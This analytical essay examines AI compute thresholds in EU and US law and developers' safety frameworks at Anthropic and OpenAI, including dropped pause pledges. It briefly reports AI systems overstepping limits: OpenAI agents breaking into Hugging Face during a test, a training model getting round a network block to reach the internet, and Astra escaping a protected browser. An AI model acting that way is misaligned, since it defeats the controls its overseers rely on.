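Whether a rule is worth adopting depends partly on how long it would last if it proved mistaken. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless rule does 1 unit of harm a year and missing a real danger does 20 units in total. If a review will reliably remove a needless rule after five years, *C* is 5 and the rule is worth adopting when the probability of danger is above 20 percent. If the rule will stay in force for 35 years whatever anyone learns, *C* is 35 and the probability has to be above 64 percent. If experts put the probability at 40 percent, the rule is worth adopting with the review but not without it. A regulator that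 wants to act early, on weak evidence, therefore has a particular reason to include a way of changing the rule. Hansen and Tickner, who want more precaution, also recommend making re-evaluation a key part of any such decision.

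## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Laws on advanced AI are early precautions too, because lawmakers wrote them before anyone could show how much harm the most capable models might do. Several apply only to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, is above a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), while American rules have used 10²⁶, ten times as many.

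### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testing for such abilities takes time, requires a trained model and produces results that experts dispute. A figure for training compute is available much earlier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that in the last two weeks before the main training run, a developer has committed its chips and settled its plans. The run typically takes two to six months.

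Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models. Cloud companies could help check how much compute a developer used without seeing its trade secrets. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Engineers can calculate the figure from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × share of the peak achieved.

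They can also calculate it from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) active at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation differs by about 6 percent. Erben and colleagues report that the hardware and model methods agree to within a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses.

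Outsiders have a harder time determining training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists 33 that it believes reached 10²⁵ FLOP, but rates only nine of these estimates as high-precision. It inferred several of the others from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on comments about the model's cost, ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A training-compute figure is therefore hard to dispute only if it comes from the developer's records, which a regulator can see if the law allows it.

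### What the thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
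| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It therefore classes the model as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

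The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

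California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10²⁶ total, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue test exempts a small company with one very large model from the heavier duties, though such a company would need rich backers to pay for the training. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that used the cost of training, but amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's.

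### Growing budgets bring in more models

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when very few models had reached it. One was OpenAI's GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold. Developers seldom publish these figures, so there may well be larger runs.

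By the hardware formula, a large cluster can now reach the threshold in days or weeks. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of that peak, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days. The 100,000 H100s that xAI had installed in Memphis by July 2024 would take about three days.

Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP covers the period up to mid-2025. The institute lists another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. It counts each base model once and does not count fine-tuned versions separately. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, Erben and colleagues projected totals from 25 to 2,007 models, a range too wide for a regulator to use in deciding how many staff to hire.

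The first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2030 ranged from 61, if investment levels off, to 528 in the most aggressive scenario. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, raising a threshold tenfold delays the problem by only about 17 months.

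Whether this growth is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to capture the most advanced models of the day should rise with the field, but one meant to capture every model with certain dangerous capabilities need not, because a model doesn't become safer when others overtake it. The AI Act leans towards the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Even under the second, lawmakers might eventually want a higher threshold, because people can get better at defending themselves against a given capability.

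### Better algorithms let capable models through

Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing by improving data, model designs and training methods. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the training compute a language model needs for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold efficiency gain each year, with an uncertainty range from a little under twofold to a little over fivefold.

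If an ability took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes 10²⁵ / *g*ᵗ FLOP. The table shows the results for annual gains of threefold and sixfold. The sixfold gain is slightly above the top of that range.

| Year | FLOP needed at a threefold yearly gain | FLOP needed at a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
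| 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the slower rate, a developer in 2026 can match a 2023 model trained with compute exactly at the EU threshold while using one twenty-seventh as much. At the faster rate, the developer needs less than half of the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission's guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

These figures assume that efficiency gains apply to dangerous abilities as much as to general performance, which nobody has shown. They also assume steady progress, but Erben and colleagues point out that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They add that measuring efficiency at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive.

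The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It built R1 on an earlier model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, for which the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 percent of R1's computing went on later training to improve its reasoning, which would bring the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported scores in mathematics and programming close to those of OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes was above the threshold. The original GPT-4 was also above it, though it was far weaker at such problems. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude GPT-4 but leave R1 even further below it.

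### Computing that the thresholds leave out

Using a model after training, called inference, also takes compute. Since o1 appeared in 2024, developers have improved answers by letting models reason at length before replying. The AI Act counts only compute meant to improve a model before its release, so longer reasoning after release can make the model more capable without affecting its legal status.

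Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. A 1,000-token reply takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model generates 100,000 tokens instead, it uses 100 times as much computing and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is unchanged. Inference is also getting cheaper to provide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

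Some computing done before a model's release is hard to classify. Developers often train a model on synthetic data, such as text generated by another model. The AI Act's preamble counts the computing used to generate this data toward the threshold, but Erben and colleagues would leave it out, partly because an auditor would struggle to tell which model had generated a given text. For distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, they would count the compute used to run the larger model during that training, but not the much greater amount used to train the larger model itself.

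Developers can also combine several trained models into one. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 10²⁶, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model, which gives 10²⁵. They found no sign that developers were merging models to avoid the rules, but they accept that this method could let a company hide compute. More generally, they warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to build models that comply on paper but defeat its purpose. Measuring training compute takes more judgment when developers keep updating models and building them from one another than when they train a model once and then release it.

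### Who can change the number

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission writes these measures itself under powers in an existing law, and they take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The US Environmental Protection Agency had no similar power to amend the Clean Air Act's 250-ton threshold.

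Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They thought the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the Commission's staff could properly examine only a limited number. Reviewers would have to weigh better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, against growing budgets and limited staff, which are reasons to raise it.

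Another option in the study is a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. But this would make planning harder for developers, a leading company could shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and the formula would still miss models that became capable through better algorithms.

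Governments pressed for a change before the duties applied. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that in January 2025 France asked for an urgent review by 2 August. Heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that Germany's government also proposed revising the criteria. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), both countries wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks from the technology, also supported a revision.

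The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The threshold seems not to have changed since. *Article 51*, the compliance company Holistic AI's copy of the law, was checked against the EU's official consolidated text. It still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ and describes the article as unchanged since its adoption.

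Raising the threshold may be difficult partly because of who would benefit. Epoch AI estimates that two models from the French company Mistral were trained with 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would probably free both from the extra duties. The Commission would have to show that it was responding to changes in the technology and not to French industrial policy. That would have been easier if it had published a schedule of reviews and begun them before any company had much to gain from a particular result.

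The Commission can correct some of the threshold's mistakes one model at a time by designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so it could have considered a model like R1 despite its low training compute. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

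A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues note that the developer may find this difficult to show when it first notifies the Commission, because the model may not exist yet, although it could point to similar models. Both procedures make the Act less rigid, but each decision requires the individual inquiry that a bright-line rule is supposed to avoid. If algorithms keep improving, the Commission will have to make more of these decisions just to keep covering models with the same abilities.

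California requires a review but has no equivalent power to designate a model. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the one based on 10²⁶ operations. Only the legislature can change them, and it can ignore the recommendations. Still, the department has to look at the evidence by a fixed date each year, whereas the AI Act's "when necessary" sets no date.

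The American executive order required the Commerce Department to set and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, and set a threshold of 10²⁶ until the department did so. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because lawmakers and officials feared that much smaller models of this kind could be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after President Biden signed it, so the department did not have to keep either number up to date for long.

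### A filter or a measure of risk

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper with Leonie Koessler. They accepted that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not determine which safeguards a model needs. They saw it as an initial filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely, and thought tests of those models should then inform the safeguards. They thought no other available measure worked as well for this purpose, and they too wanted regulators to update the numbers.

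Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized the thresholds in an essay the same year as shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other indicators of risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, similarly doubts that training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk.

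Although their conclusions differ, Hooker and Heim both want the numbers updated and used alongside other measures. The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because a false alarm is a fairly small burden if it leads only to a notice and some tests. The EU's duties, however, go well beyond a notice. The argument is weaker for capable models below the threshold, which may never face the tests that would reveal their abilities. The EU's power to designate models fills part of this gap, provided that someone notices the model. California's law has no comparable power.

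Zero-tolerance food limits only became stricter as tests improved, but a compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Larger budgets push ordinary models over it, while better algorithms let capable ones stay under it. No single new number solves both problems, because a threshold low enough to catch R1 in 2025 would also have caught many older and weaker models. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators who lower the number might have to add conditions such as a model's date of development, which would help exclude the old models but make the rule more complicated.

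## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do. The companies that build the most advanced models have also tried to write rules about the abilities themselves. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply specified safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. In the strictest version, a developer that can't provide them must stop.

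This kind of rule already allows for new findings, much as Kydland and Prescott wanted. But the company that makes the promise also runs the tests and interprets the results. It can change the promise by publishing a new document, as the FDA could with its blood guidance.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. When announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right protections for models several generations away. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily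 pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up.

Anthropic wanted the policy to influence its own staff, but it also hoped that rivals would copy it and that a model crossing a threshold would give governments a reason to act. It already doubted that one company could provide the safeguards it had in mind for the most capable models, such as strong protection against misuse by hostile states, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time they were needed.

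Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. To comply, it developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. It reports that the costs were reasonable. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months.

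### The pledge to pause goes

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. It lists the protections that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do and, separately, a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

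Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would go against the policy's intent.

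Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition". An anonymous commentary, Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, quotes the new policy's argument that a pause by one developer while careless ones carried on could lead to "a world that is less safe".

The sharpest dispute was over whether Anthropic had ever bound itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. A critic replied in the essay's discussion on LessWrong, a web forum, that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy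 was binding. He said they had offered it as the explicit commitment to hold the company to, unlike vaguer promises about not speeding up AI progress.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some dismissed AI companies' safety commitments in general as worthless. If employees used the pledge to reassure critics, Anthropic gained some of the benefits of a precommitment while keeping its discretion.

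### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides.

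In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI stopped some of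 its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, based on evidence set out in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. These examples cover few products, but the definition requires "many" systems, so OpenAI had to use some judgment and leaned towards caution.

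Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve.

Reaching the highest level therefore delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. This was consistent with the framework, which required sufficient safeguards for Critical models but did not forbid them. However, sufficiency is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and OpenAI judged whether its own safeguards met it.

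### Tests that run out

Anthropic, too, has applied safeguards before it knew whether a model had passed a threshold, because its biology tests could not settle the question. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge probably can't help much with a weapon, so failure is good evidence of safety. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, which removes that evidence but does not establish that they could guide someone through the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic also notes that such trials take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the trials end.

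Tests of longer tasks have a similar ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported in May 2026 that METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

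As a hypothetical example, suppose a model with a time horizon of *h* hours succeeds at a task of *t* hours with probability 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), and the longest tasks in the test take 8 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon would solve an average of about 6.7 out of ten 8-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon would solve 8. Chance can easily produce a gap of that size, so the test can't reliably distinguish a model from one with twice its horizon. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and pay skilled people to attempt them.

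Zero-tolerance residue limits grew stricter as chemists detected smaller amounts, whereas capability tests stop giving useful results as models approach the threshold. A shipment of shrimp passed if the laboratory found nothing, but a developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" an ability treats an unclear result as a positive one. In practice, the safeguards then begin when tests can no longer rule out the ability, which may be well below the level of danger the framework describes. That is reasonable if the safeguards are a small burden, but if they include stopping work, the developer has a strong motive to rewrite the rule.

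### A threshold of two

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even harder to test, because it concerns the company's own rate of progress. The danger is that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can check them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" its models to improve at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

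In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

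METR also studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on a broad index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The policy uses a somewhat different baseline, but the interval is too wide to settle the question anyway.

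On 10 November, in documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Relying on forecasts makes sense because benchmark scores reflect only how fast research was going some months earlier. But the decision is harder to check because Anthropic has not published its forecasts.

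Under version 3.0, meeting this threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep fuller records of its development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and do more research on security and alignment (making models behave as intended).

### Pauses without a pledge

Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also postponed training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that stopping AI development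 altogether is infeasible and undesirable, and wants legislation to limit its speed.

OpenAI also stopped work for reasons other than a capability threshold. On 20 September a model in training got round a network block and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

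Anthropic's earlier decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release fits this pattern. The LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes a passage from the company's safety documentation stating that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. In these cases, people at the companies used their discretion to act cautiously. But they can end a pause as freely as they began it, and nobody outside can hold them to a condition they never stated.

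### Mistaken pledges or growing danger

The best case for Anthropic is that experience had shown its old pledge to be badly designed. The company had hoped that tests would show when a model crossed a threshold and that others would then act. By February 2026 it had evidence against both, and good reason to think that it could not provide the highest safeguards alone. If pausing would only let less careful developers take the lead, keeping the pledge could do harm. Anthropic changed the policy openly, before it reached the higher levels, and later delayed a model when no pledge required it to. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that several of the company's choices involved substantial sacrifices, including the delay to Mythos and support for California's SB 53.

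The critics' strongest argument is that Anthropic had learned nothing that made the danger look smaller. In the same announcement, it admitted that it could no longer make a strong argument that biological risk from its models was low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

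Competition was also foreseeable. A company that promises to stop when its safeguards fall behind must expect some rivals to carry on, and its promise had to withstand the temptation to follow them, as with the houses on the flood plain. The fear that some safeguards might be unattainable is also a weak reason to drop the pledge, which was written for exactly that situation.

Each of Anthropic's reasons supports some change to the policy, but a narrower one than it made:

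| What Anthropic learned | Change it supports by itself |
|---|---|
| Tests often can't show whether a model has passed a threshold | Apply safeguards when a developer can't rule the ability out |
| One company may be unable to provide the highest safeguards | Seek help from governments, and pause until it arrives |
| Rivals and governments have not followed | Make the pause depend on what named rivals do |

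On this evidence, the critics are closer to the truth about February 2026. The pledge doesn't meet the second condition for an outlived rule, because the evidence supporting it did not disappear. Anthropic learned that its measuring tools were poor and its promise was burdensome, but the evidence of danger stayed the same or grew. Its strongest remaining argument is that a pause by one company could increase the total risk. That may be true, but it depends on how rivals would respond, which nobody has measured.

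OpenAI's record is less clear. Its 2025 revision moved persuasion, such as the use of AI in political campaigns, out of the framework. The announcement lists criteria for the risks OpenAI would track, including that they be measurable and severe, but cites no finding that persuasion had become less dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its practice as evidence of danger grew. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by the end of November. A rewrite made as models reach the thresholds could improve safeguards or set thresholds that are more convenient for OpenAI, and readers will need the new text and the reasons for it to tell which.

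### A record that outsiders could check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since February to two thresholds, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would rather they honoured it even then. To judge such a change, an outsider would need to know whether the developer made it because it had overestimated the danger, or because of an unreliable test, an unaffordable safeguard or a rival's behaviour.

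It would also help if the company had stated beforehand what would justify a change. OpenAI partly did this in 2025. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's dated archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the original wording of one goal, its January 2027 deadline and the date in October 2026 when the company says it met the goal. A similar archive for thresholds could include the test results available on the day of each change.

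Some of that evidence would have to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but he also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public wording was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97, and the difference came to light only because an outside evaluator had read both versions.

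Whenever a developer changes a threshold, an evaluator with that access could judge the company's current models under both the old wording and the new. If a model would have triggered safeguards or a pause under the old wording but not the new, the evaluator could publish that fact without revealing how the model works. The company would then have to explain why the old trigger was wrong.
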